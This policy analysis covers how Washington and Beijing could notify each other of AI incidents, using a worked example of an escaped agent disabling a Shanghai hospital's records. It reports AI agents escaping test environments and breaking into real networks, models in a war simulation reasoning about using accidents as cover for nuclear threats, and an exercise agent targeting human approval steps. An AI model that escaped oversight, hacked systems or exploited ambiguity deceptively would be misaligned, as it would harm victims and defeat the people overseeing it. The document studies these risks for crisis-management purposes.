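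The middle tier is called "notification" because "reporting" suggests regulation. A company reports to an authority that can fine it, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other as its regulator. Their notifications would also be voluntary, which makes the arrangement easier to agree on but means a government could stay silent without breaking any promise.

The older treaties suggest that this is less of a drawback than it might seem. The 1971 agreement was binding, but Moscow could still keep quiet about a false alarm because it decided for itself whether the agreement covered it. The 1986 convention requires states to report nuclear accidents that may affect other states and lets them choose whether to report the rest.

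Washington and Beijing could combine the two differently. They could let each side decide whether to volunteer a warning, but agree on the form and timing of any warning it sends. They could also promise to answer each other's questions within a fixed time, as countries do under the health regulations.

### The OECD's form

The OECD's reporting framework is one possible starting point for a standard template. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes and reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory:

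- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The OECD framework makes the date, the country, the AI system's name and its developer optional, so a report could be complete without the time and place that the nuclear convention requires in the first message. This suits the OECD's aim of letting almost anyone report an incident so that policymakers can study patterns. A journalist, for example, may not know which model was involved. A warning between governments should have to include all four facts. Perset and colleagues expect that others who use the framework may want to make more of its fields mandatory.

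Some of the optional fields are well suited to a warning, including how much autonomy the system had, whether several AI systems interacted, whether critical infrastructure was involved and what anyone has done to stop the incident. But no field on the form directly covers whether a government ordered the act, whether the incident is still under way or what the recipient should do next, which an official in Beijing would probably want to know first.

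### First, follow-up and closing messages

A government that waits until it can fill in every field will send its warning too late. The nuclear convention avoids this delay with a short first message followed by fuller ones. The table adapts that approach to an AI agent loose in a foreign network. The times are illustrative because the two governments have published none.

| Message | When to send it | What it is for |
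|---|---|---|
| First | Within an hour of the government hearing from the company | To explain that nobody ordered the intrusion, and to help the victim limit the damage |
| Follow-up | At the time promised in the previous message, even if there is no news | To fill in the gaps |
| Correction | As soon as the sender finds an important mistake | To stop the recipient from acting on it |
| Closing | When the agent has stopped and both sides have checked their systems | To end the alert and list what remains unknown |

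Promising a time for the next message matters because the recipient may otherwise take silence to mean that something has changed. Sending a follow-up with no news takes almost no effort.

The one-hour limit would not suit every incident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure. In that case, even an hour might be too long, and the first message could be a single sentence. Notice of a harmless escape from a test could wait until the next morning.

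Meeting a one-hour deadline would also require technical staff available at night. Lee and Hedlin noted in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that the main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Early messages will contain mistakes, so the sender should mark how sure it is of each statement and what the statement is based on. The labels "confirmed", "probable" and "not known" would probably be enough. "We searched the logs and found no other victims" is different from "we know of no other victims", which would be true even if nobody had looked. Fireworks AI's early assurance that it had seen no sign of leaked model data shows how easily a reader can mistake a lack of evidence for good news.

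The sender should also separate what happened from why it happened. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its early explanation of why its models had attacked real companies. A first message that included that explanation would have needed a correction, and a suspicious reader might then have doubted the rest of the message.

### What to leave out

The OECD's form has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident. These steps would help a safety researcher, but if an agent got in through an unpatched flaw, they would also show readers how to break into every other system with the same flaw. The notification should instead describe how to recognise the intruder and what to switch off. If the flaw is in widely used software, the sender can alert the software's maker at the same time, so that the maker can fix it for all users.

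The sender can usually omit several other things:

- the results of tests of what the model can do, beyond what the victim needs to defend itself
- the names of victims in other countries, which would show a rival where those countries are weak
- patients' data and other private information that the agent copied
- theories about who else might be involved

Elmgren and Koh propose a rule against attribution. It works for accusations, but it can't extend to the sender's own conduct, because the main reason for sending the message is to say "We did not order this," which is a statement about attribution.

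A leaked model needs some extra fields, such as which safeguards the thief has escaped, and some extra secrecy about how to identify copies.

The governments also have to agree on who may see the message. Under the nuclear convention, a recipient may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence, whereas WHO generally may not share a country's notification with other states until certain conditions are met, such as the disease spreading across borders. For AI, the nuclear rule seems better for advice on protection, because Beijing would need to pass that advice to hundreds of hospitals within hours. Technical details of the flaw could stay confidential. If the message kept the advice separate from those details, an official could forward the advice without asking permission.

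### The hospital at hour two

Suppose the hospital whose patient records an American company's agent disabled is in Shanghai. Forty minutes after the records go down, the company notices and calls federal officials. This is optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At hour two, staff in Shanghai are working on paper and don't know who the intruder is. Washington's first message could contain seven points, with the details invented for the example:

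1. **Event.** An AI agent has entered the hospital's network and disabled its patient records. The company's logs show the commands. *Confirmed.*
2. **Origin.** An American company was testing the agent, which got out of its test environment. The message names the company and the model. *Confirmed.*
3. **Orders.** The US agencies that carry out cyber operations have checked and were not running this agent. *Confirmed.* No employee of the company directed it at the hospital. *Probable; the company is still checking.*
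4. **Status.** The company shut the agent down 70 minutes after the records failed, which ended its activity. *Probable.* Programs it left behind may still be running. *Not known.*
5. **Spread.** The agent also contacted two other addresses in China. *Confirmed.* Whether it got in is *not known*.
6. **Protection.** The hospital should disconnect the records server, keep its backups offline and save its logs. The message lists the agent's file names and the addresses it used.
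7. **Next contact.** An engineer at the company is available by phone now, and Washington will write again at hour six.

The third point is the most valuable and may take the longest to check. A State Department official might not know about a secret operation, and a false denial would do great harm. If the agencies have not answered in time, Washington should send the other six points and say that it is still checking the third, because the hospital needs the advice on protection whatever the answer is.

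Lawyers would probably want the message to call the intruder "an American company's agent" rather than "our agent", because a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own. They would also leave out any mention of compensation, and neither change would make the message less useful at hour two.

### The correction at hour twenty

The hospital restores its records at hour nine. At hour nineteen, the company discovers that part of the first message was wrong, and an hour later Washington sends a correction.

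| Subject | First message, hour two | Correction, hour twenty | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The shutdown had probably ended the agent's activity | Wrong: a program it left behind kept running until hour five | Search the hospital's logs up to hour five, not just the first 70 minutes |
| Spread | The agent had contacted two other addresses, with unknown results | It entered a clinic's booking system and failed to enter the other system | Replace the clinic's passwords and check its bookings |
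| Orders | Probably no employee had directed the agent at the hospital | Confirmed: the company has checked every instruction that staff gave it | Nothing |
| The flaw | Not mentioned | The software's maker has released a repair | Install it on every system that uses the software |

The correction should start with the mistake about the agent's status, because someone in Shanghai may have acted on it. If technicians had stopped searching the logs at the 70-minute mark, they would have missed almost four hours of activity. The correction should also explain how the company found the mistake, so that the hospital can look for the same traces.

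A correction may make Beijing wonder what else was wrong. Washington had marked the statement as probable and warned about leftover programs, so it can now resolve a doubt it had already admitted. If it had written that the agent was "fully contained", it would have to withdraw that assurance.

The closing message could follow some days later, once the hospital and the clinic had checked their systems. It would give the final times, confirm that the repair worked and list any questions the two sides still could not answer. They could leave the question of fault until the separate review that Godek and Elmgren propose.

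## The channel: who answers, and whether anyone does

Washington's first message about the Shanghai hospital is useful only if someone in Beijing reads and acts on it. A message sent from Washington at 2 p.m. on a Friday in winter arrives in Beijing at 3 a.m. on Saturday. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP in November that one of the real questions about the new channel is who "sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government has said publicly. Both have run crisis links before, and some worked much better than others.

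### Washington and Moscow

The 1963 link carried written messages between teleprinters, although films show it as a red telephone. Freeman and McFarland explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that text gave each side time to read carefully before answering. Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages of literature, so they would soon have noticed a fault.

One of the best uses of the hotline between Washington and Moscow came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft to the scene. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war. An AI channel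 would often be used in the same way, to explain something alarming that the other side can already see.

The two governments used the link again during the 1973 Middle East war, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes, and over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Lawfare. A hotline can correct a mistake about what the other side is doing, but it can't make the other side stop. The link worked when President Jimmy Carter demanded a withdrawal from Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

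The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle more ordinary business. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes a secure, round-the-clock link that carries short notices in fixed formats, mostly to implement arms control agreements. The duty officers don't negotiate, and most notices need no decision from senior officials.

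The centres kept working even after relations collapsed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices it required. But it kept giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, while the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia, Russia warned Washington through the centres about half an hour before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although it said it was not obliged to.

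This is the best evidence that a channel can survive very bad relations between states. It is weaker evidence about AI, because governments use the centres to report their own actions. Al-Sayed points out that private companies do most frontier AI research, and argues that copying the centres would be pointless unless states also regulated those companies.

The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016, President Barack Obama used the link to warn President Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning got through, but its effect is hard to judge. Nobody disrupted the vote count a week later, but Russian propaganda about the election continued online. Obama's message was also an accusation, which is harder to answer than notice of an accident.

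### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also have several links on paper. They announced a telephone line between their presidents in 1998, agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, and added video to the defence link in 2015. In 2016, they set up a hotline for cybercrime and related issues. Freeman and McFarland found that these links have mostly failed when relations were tense. The table shows the main cases they describe, including some in which officials tried other means of contact.

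| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
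| 2020 | Beijing feared that Trump would start a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart over the defence link and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused Austin's call over the defence link |

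Accounts of 2001 differ. Karson and Koh write that calls on the line between the two capitals went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. The ambassador's call did eventually get an answer, so Karson and Koh may mean a different call.

These cases probably make the links look somewhat worse than they are, because a failed call during a crisis gets more attention than a call that prevents one. The failures still matter, because an AI channel would exist mainly for crises.

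The defence link is also slow by design. A call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. If Washington had asked for a call when the Shanghai hospital lost its records, the two sides would have spoken 39 hours after the hospital restored them. The 2016 cyber hotline is closer in subject to an AI channel, but neither government has publicly described using it in a crisis.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 has a better record, though it provides for talks rather than a hotline. Officers from both armed forces meet under it to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Beijing suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest was in Shanghai in November, the same week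 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports.

Both sides recovered from the 20-month gap in their regular talks, but a gap that long would be disastrous for a hotline. The official AI talks of 2024 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side had staffed the talks. An AI channel therefore has to keep working through American elections as well as disputes with Beijing.

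### Why Beijing lets the phone ring

Freeman and McFarland compare hotlines to "seatbelts for speeders". Washington sees a hotline as safety equipment for ships and aircraft that will meet near China anyway, but Beijing objects to the American operations there in the first place. If a hotline makes those operations less likely to end in war, they become less risky for Washington, which may then carry out more of them. On this view, a Chinese general who answers promptly helps the United States continue these operations.

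They also give other explanations for the silence. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and staying silent can do both. Officials lower in the hierarchy have little authority, and direct contact with a foreign government could expose them to charges of foreign influence. So they don't want to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is not the military equal of the United States, so it can't safely be as open.

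These explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem is the hierarchy, Beijing could solve it by authorizing a duty officer in advance to accept messages. If Beijing uses silence as leverage, a low-profile technical office may help, since few people would notice whether it answered. If Beijing believes the channel itself encourages American recklessness, neither change would help much.

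Beijing does sometimes answer, as it did in 2020, when it feared an American attack and Milley called to offer reassurance. An American company's agent loose in a Chinese network might produce the same kind of fear, and Washington would again be calling to reassure. But Jiang refused Washington's call for days after the Belgrade bombing, which was also an American accident and had killed three Chinese journalists. Beijing may be more willing to listen before anyone has been hurt than after.

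If instead a Chinese company's agent got into an American power grid, Washington would call to demand an explanation. That would be closer to the balloon incident, when China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. So the channel might work better when the agent is American.

The objection about speeding also applies to AI, though less directly. An AI channel would not make it safer for American ships to sail near Taiwan, but Beijing could complain that Washington lets its companies test hacking agents carelessly because it can always apologise afterwards. The best answer is that each notification would add to a written list of American failures that Beijing could raise at the next meeting, while unreported accidents would give Beijing much less to complain about.

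Some Chinese experts now want such links too. Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI, and Xiao of Tsinghua suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Karson and Koh also see a possible good sign in Xi's comment after the May summit in Beijing that both sides should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels. These are only modest evidence that Beijing would answer, because it has a long history of negotiating channels after one crisis and ignoring them in the next.

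Freeman and McFarland want Washington to keep crisis links but stop relying on them. They suggest a nonpartisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when administrations change. They also recommend quiet, regular meetings like those the two governments held from the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other. Some of those meetings were reportedly little more than shouting matches, but the talks are credited with reducing the risk of conflict at several points.

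Unofficial talks can help too. Before Milley's call in 2020, retired officials and scholars had passed Beijing's fears on to the Pentagon. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has continued through periods of tension, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Such groups can reveal that the other side is worried, but they would be too slow to stop an agent that is moving between hospitals.

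The most practical suggestion for AI is to ask less of the person who answers. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's idea of a text link that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. American officials wanted a conversation in 2022 and 2023, but in the hospital case Washington would need only a duty officer to confirm receipt and forward the advice on protection. Neither step would commit Beijing to a view of the incident.

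A sender can learn something even from an unanswered message. War on the Rocks argues that a rival's departure from behaviour the two sides have come to expect can serve as an early warning. That works only if the expectation is well established. On a new channel, silence from Beijing might be a political signal or might mean that nobody was on duty.

### Designs for an AI channel

A warning about an AI incident must reach the right office within an hour or so, at any time of day, and someone there must understand it. If the incident looks like an attack, the warning must also reach people who can hold back a response. The channel also has to stay open when the two governments are quarrelling, which is when they are most likely to misread each other.

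Karson and Koh have worked out one option in detail. The State Department would lead for the United States, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry would be the State Department's counterpart and would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The State Department already runs the American nuclear centre, so it has the procedures and equipment for this kind of work. CAISI has testing agreements with the leading American developers and would know whom to call.

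Karson and Koh suggest a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The nuclear centre is similar, with a State Department official as director and an active-duty military officer as deputy. In China, the Cyberspace Administration might lead, because it has the technical staff and is close to senior leaders. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh think it should take part as a state body.

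The design depends on messages reaching technical staff without first going up the political chain. Given what Freeman and McFarland report about Chinese officials, this may be the hardest part to obtain. China's leaders would probably have to issue a standing order allowing the duty officer to acknowledge any notification and forward its technical contents at once. CAISI would also need staff on duty at night, which would be hard for such a small agency.

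Godek and Elmgren propose something larger, a standing dialogue with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's rules
- setting up procedures for notification
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both civilian and military bodies. The two governments would phase this in, using the maritime talks as a model. Existing defence links would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone straying off course.

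In an overnight emergency, only the notification procedures would be of much use. But the other functions would make a notification easier to understand, since the duty officers would already share definitions and know which companies to ask. The proposals are also compatible, because Karson and Koh want their channel to be part of an official dialogue or run alongside it. In the larger version, a dispute over one subgroup could delay the rest.

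Jiang's military hotline is for faster and more dangerous cases, such as automated defences that escalate before humans can intervene. According to The Straits Times, one government could use the line to tell another that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is especially useful because it may be the only one a government can honestly give in the first hour.

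*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in routine contact before an AI crisis happens. Any of the other designs could adopt this advice, but it does not alone determine which office should answer.

Xiao proposes the smallest step, contact points. Each agency would name someone to call in an emergency, and the arrangement could later grow into a fuller mechanism. Xiao also identifies an "expertise-authority gap" that complicates every design. The people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis.

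The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The same mismatch would be worse on an incident channel. If an American engineer sent a list of malicious file names to a Chinese diplomat on a Saturday morning, the diplomat might spend an hour looking for someone who could use it.

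The table rates the designs on the four demands, judging by how the older links performed.

| Design | Speed | Technical skill | Access to leaders | Survival of a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department and CAISI, with China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration | Good, if duty officers may forward messages without approval | Good | Indirect | Fair |
| Standing dialogue with subgroups | Depends on its notification procedures | Good, especially with companies present | Fair, through the appointed representatives | Fair; the talks it copies stopped for 20 months, then resumed |
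| Military hotline | Good in principle, though the existing one needs 48 hours | Good on weapons, weak on companies' agents | Good | Poor |
| Habit of routine contact | Better with practice | Better with practice | None by itself | Uncertain |
| Contact points between agencies | Good, if someone is always on call | Depends on the agency | Weak | Uncertain |

None of these channels does everything well, because the technical staff who understand an incident are not the leaders who can restrain an army. Washington and Moscow dealt with this by setting up separate links for leaders and duty officers. The United States and China could do the same. Most notifications would go between technical offices, and the presidents' line would carry a short second message if an AI agent had entered, for example, a network used for nuclear command.

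### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because they think political shocks may disrupt military institutions more easily. Events after Pelosi's visit partly support them. Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks but also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including work on climate change and illegal drugs. The climate talks resumed after about three months. Cooperation on drugs took more than a year to resume, and the military maritime talks took 20 months.

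Earlier cases give less reason to rely on civilian channels. In 2014, after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties, Beijing pulled out of a diplomat-led joint working group on cybersecurity, but the two armed forces still reached two new agreements that year. Jiang Zemin's silence in 1999 and the foreign ministry's delay in 2001 also occurred outside military channels. An AI incident is likely to resemble a hacking dispute more than a climate meeting, so a civilian host may offer less protection than Karson and Koh hope.

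The better argument for civilian hosts is that most incidents will involve companies. CAISI can call a developer's engineers and understand what they tell it, whereas a defence ministry would have to build those contacts from nothing. A message from the Pentagon about an intrusion at a Chinese hospital could also alarm Beijing, which might wonder why the American military knew about it.

Military hosts would do better in the rarer and more dangerous cases. If an agent gets into a missile force's network, officers will be the first to decide how to react, and they will want to hear from other officers. The Pentagon is also best placed to check whether one of its own units is responsible, whereas a civilian official in Washington might wait hours for that answer. China's foreign ministry has little authority over the armed forces, so a warning sent to the ministry could be held up before it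 reaches them.

A civilian office with a military officer on its staff seems the best compromise. The American nuclear centre has worked this way for decades. All AI notifications would go through that office, which would copy any that concerned a military system to the defence link. This would also reduce the risk that each side of the bureaucracy assumes the other has sent the warning. China would need a similar arrangement, but its leaders may be reluctant to give a foreign ministry official a direct line to military commanders.

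Leaving the channel with the trade negotiators would be worse than either. They have excellent access to both presidents, but they are not experts on AI agents, and a tariff dispute could shut the channel down.

### Routine use or emergencies only

A channel that the two governments use only in emergencies costs less than one they use routinely, reveals less, gives Beijing fewer meetings to cancel and spares officials from reading trivial messages. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating measures like these can become an end in itself and distract from their practical benefits, a danger that grows with the number of meetings.

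But a line that goes unused becomes less reliable, because people change jobs and phone numbers go out of date. After two quiet years, the officer on duty may never have seen a real notification. Any message on such a line would also be frightening just because it arrived. The most reliable links have been used often. Operators tested the 1963 link every hour, and the nuclear centres have handled thousands of notices, so a real warning would reach people who knew what to do with it.

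Even a channel in regular use can be suspended, as the maritime talks were. It probably helped the nuclear centres that their routine messages are dull, require no travel, and would bring little publicity if stopped. An AI channel should therefore get most of its practice from short written messages. Meetings can supplement these, but the channel should keep working if the two governments stop holding them.

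Real incidents alone might not give officers enough practice, so the two sides would also need to run tests. If the channel carried 40 notifications a year and ten officers shared the shifts in Beijing, each would handle about four a year, and some would go many months without one.

A good test would check whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it, as well as whether the connection works. Once a week, at an unannounced hour, one office could send the other a report of an invented incident and ask for a receipt and the name of the engineer on call. If the receipt came back within minutes but the name didn't arrive until Monday, both governments would know that a warning sent at night could reach Beijing without reaching a hospital that needed it.

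## Why a state would tell, and why another would believe it

A weekly drill can show that a warning gets through. It can't show that Washington would send a real one, or that Beijing would believe it. The case for notification rests on four claims:

1. The sender gains by telling. Otherwise it will keep quiet.
2. The receiver learns something from the message. Otherwise the message changes nothing.
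3. The message arrives before the receiver decides how to respond.
4. The habit of warning each other does not make either side more reckless. Otherwise the channel could cause more crises than it prevents.

None of these requires the two governments to trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that both sides only have to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. That may be enough to set up a channel, but whoever receives a message still has to decide whether it is true.

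### What the sender gains and risks

The main benefit of telling is that the victim may decide not to retaliate. If the damage is visible, as at the Shanghai hospital, the victim will look for a culprit anyway, so telling is a fairly easy choice. The choice is harder when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion.

Suppose that telling causes a government one unit of trouble, and that getting caught after keeping quiet causes five. On these invented numbers, silence is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Several victims in 2026 noticed nothing, so a cynical official might keep quiet. But other people can find out and talk. OpenAI employees told Reuters about the German wiki, and the research lab Transluce told Canada about attempts to hack its national library. Beijing can probably count on silence more than Washington can, because Chinese journalists and employees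 have less freedom to talk.

A state that causes an accident may even prefer that the other side misread it. In the nuclear crises simulated in *AI Arms and Influence*, only the AI model responsible for an accidental move was told that it was an accident, and models sometimes tried to exploit this. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident had made it look unpredictable, and that it could use this against its opponent.

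An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the simulation's accidents only made moves more aggressive, and that a 5–15% chance of an accident on each nuclear-level move is not small. These objections are a good reason to distrust the simulation's figures on how often crises end in nuclear war, but they matter less here because accidents that look aggressive are the ones a government would need to explain.

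Admitting fault also invites blame. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and moving against a strategic asset. A real government might likewise be most hesitant to disclose an incident involving a company it had promoted. The players also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more broadly, including with potential adversaries.

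Blaming the AI may not help the sender much. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. A hospital losing its records is much less serious than soldiers dying, but the result suggests that a victim can believe the sender and still want to punish it.

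But staying silent only delays the blame, and the state is then blamed for the cover-up as well. Albanese criticised OpenAI both for breaking into the Medicare portal and for taking so long to reveal it. A government that reports an accident early can also show that it is dealing with the people responsible, for instance by suspending the company's tests.

### Secrets and bargaining

A notification can give away more than the sender intends. In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, points out that AI is spreading through almost all military and civilian systems. The openness needed to build confidence could therefore expose weaknesses or make a government worry about espionage. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of how well a model can hack,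 which could also help someone train a model to hack. Players in the American exercises that Smith and colleagues ran worried that other states would take advantage while the United States was dealing with a large cyberattack, and wanted ways to deter them.

These are good reasons to limit what a message contains, but most of them concern much deeper cooperation than a warning requires. The Shanghai hospital needs file names, addresses and times, but not the company's hacking tests.

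Intelligence sources are harder to protect. Suppose American spies are inside a Chinese ministry's network when they see an American company's AI agent enter it. A warning based on what they saw would reveal that they were there. Washington could instead ask the company to search its logs for the ministry's network addresses, and then report only what the company found. This would take some hours, and if the logs showed nothing, Washington would have to either withhold the warning or expose its spies' access.

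Either government could also try to win concessions in exchange for its cooperation. Beijing might refuse to confirm that it had received a warning until Washington relaxed its chip controls, or Washington might withhold warnings until Chinese companies stopped distilling American models. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to the Korea Times opinion piece *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The piece argues for keeping the talks separate from the economic contest, but that will be difficult while trade negotiators run them.

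Warning China about a runaway agent benefits the United States if it prevents retaliation against American networks, even if Beijing gives nothing in return. Some Americans would object that reassuring China is a concession. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) answer a similar objection to a more ambitious idea, that the United States should convince its rivals it would not use a huge lead in AI to threaten their survival. They reply that the United States would do this for its own benefit, to make a war less likely, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. A warning about a runaway agent would require much less of the United States.

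### How much a denial is worth

A Chinese official would have some reason to doubt a message blaming a private company. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers viewed Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program played the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A deliberate attacker would also have good reason to claim an accident. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise in which an adaptive AI agent attacked American systems during a Taiwan crisis. The agent targeted training data, access keys and the steps at which humans approve decisions. CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow American mobilisation while keeping its role ambiguous. Claiming that a Chinese company had lost control of an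 agent would be a convenient way to do that.

An example with invented figures shows how much the receiver should change its mind. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. Washington says it was an accident. Beijing thinks Washington would say this in 95% of accidents and 70% of attacks, so it should lower its estimate of an attack to about 33%.

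If 40 of 100 such intrusions were attacks and 60 were accidents, Washington would claim an accident in 28 of the attacks and 57 of the accidents. Of those 85 claims, 28 would be false, so a claim lowers the chance that an intrusion was an attack from 40% to about 33%.

Now suppose Washington also supplies proof, such as stopping the agent at a time it announced beforehand. Beijing thinks a sender would supply such proof in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Out of 60 accidents and 40 attacks, proof would then come with 48 of the accidents and four of the attacks. Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack would fall from 40% to four in 52, or about 8%.

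| What Beijing has seen | Accidents | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intrusion | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| A claim that it was an accident | 57 | 28 | 33% |
| No such claim | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| Proof | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| No proof | 12 | 36 | 75% |

The proof changes Beijing's mind more than the claim of an accident does, because it is better evidence that the incident was not an attack. An honest sender is eight times as likely as an attacker to supply the proof, but only about 1.4 times as likely to claim an accident.

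The calculation also shows how slow reporting by companies could make an honest denial less believable. Suppose American companies often noticed break-ins too late, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, so that Washington could promptly claim an accident in only half of the real cases. An attacker would not face this delay. Beijing would hear 30 true claims of an accident and 28 false ones, and a prompt denial would raise its estimate of an attack from 40% to 48%, because it would look like a story prepared in advance.

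Proof is less reassuring to a government that already strongly suspects an attack. If Beijing had initially put the chance of an attack at 80%, perhaps because the two countries were close to war over Taiwan, the same proof would lower that only to 33%, and few leaders would ignore a one-in-three chance that someone had attacked their power grid.

### What could serve as proof

Scholars of international relations call this kind of proof a costly signal, meaning an action that would require too great a sacrifice from a sender with different intentions. A government that mobilises its army in a crisis, for example, shows that it is willing to make sacrifices for what it wants. After an AI accident, the most useful proof requires little sacrifice from an honest sender but a large one from an attacker.

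| Proof | Why an attacker would avoid it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the victim before it has noticed anything | It reveals a hidden operation | The victim may have noticed already |
| Stopping the agent at an announced time | The attack ends | A spy may already have the files, and nobody can switch off a stolen copy |
| Revealing how the agent got in and what it left behind | The victim can shut the attacker out | The attacker may have another way in |
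| Showing the victim the agent's logs | They may contain the order to attack | The sender, or the agent, may have falsified them |
| Suspending the company's tests until a review ends | It delays the attacker's next operation | A government could move the work elsewhere |

Logs are most convincing if they match records that the victim made itself and has not shared with the sender. Hugging Face and OpenAI settled their case in a day by comparing evidence in roughly this way. In another reply to Sisson, Sun similarly suggests that crisis channels include technical checks to distinguish real failures from deliberate hostile acts, and a detailed system for recording AI errors by type.

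CSET, the Georgetown University centre that studies emerging technology, has applied four kinds of costly signal to AI, and Patell and Guest use the same four. Each could have a version for incidents:

- Tying hands means making a promise that is expensive to break. A president could state publicly that nobody ordered the intrusion.
- Sunk costs are costs the sender pays at the start and can't recover, such as giving up knowledge of a secret flaw.
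- Installment costs fall due over time. The company could let foreign experts inspect its logs every month for a year.
- Reducible costs come first, but the sender can recover some of them later. A company could suspend its tests and resume them once a review had confirmed the accident.

Reducible costs seem especially suitable because an honest sender can expect to recover more of them than an attacker can. A public statement is probably the weakest of these signals. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States had benefited.

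They also describe two reasons signals of restraint may fail. A state's intentions can change when new people take power, and a signal that looks like a real sacrifice today may look trivial once AI has made the state much stronger. Both are serious problems for a promise about the future, but they matter much less for a notification, which only has to establish a fact about the past, such as whether someone ordered an intrusion.

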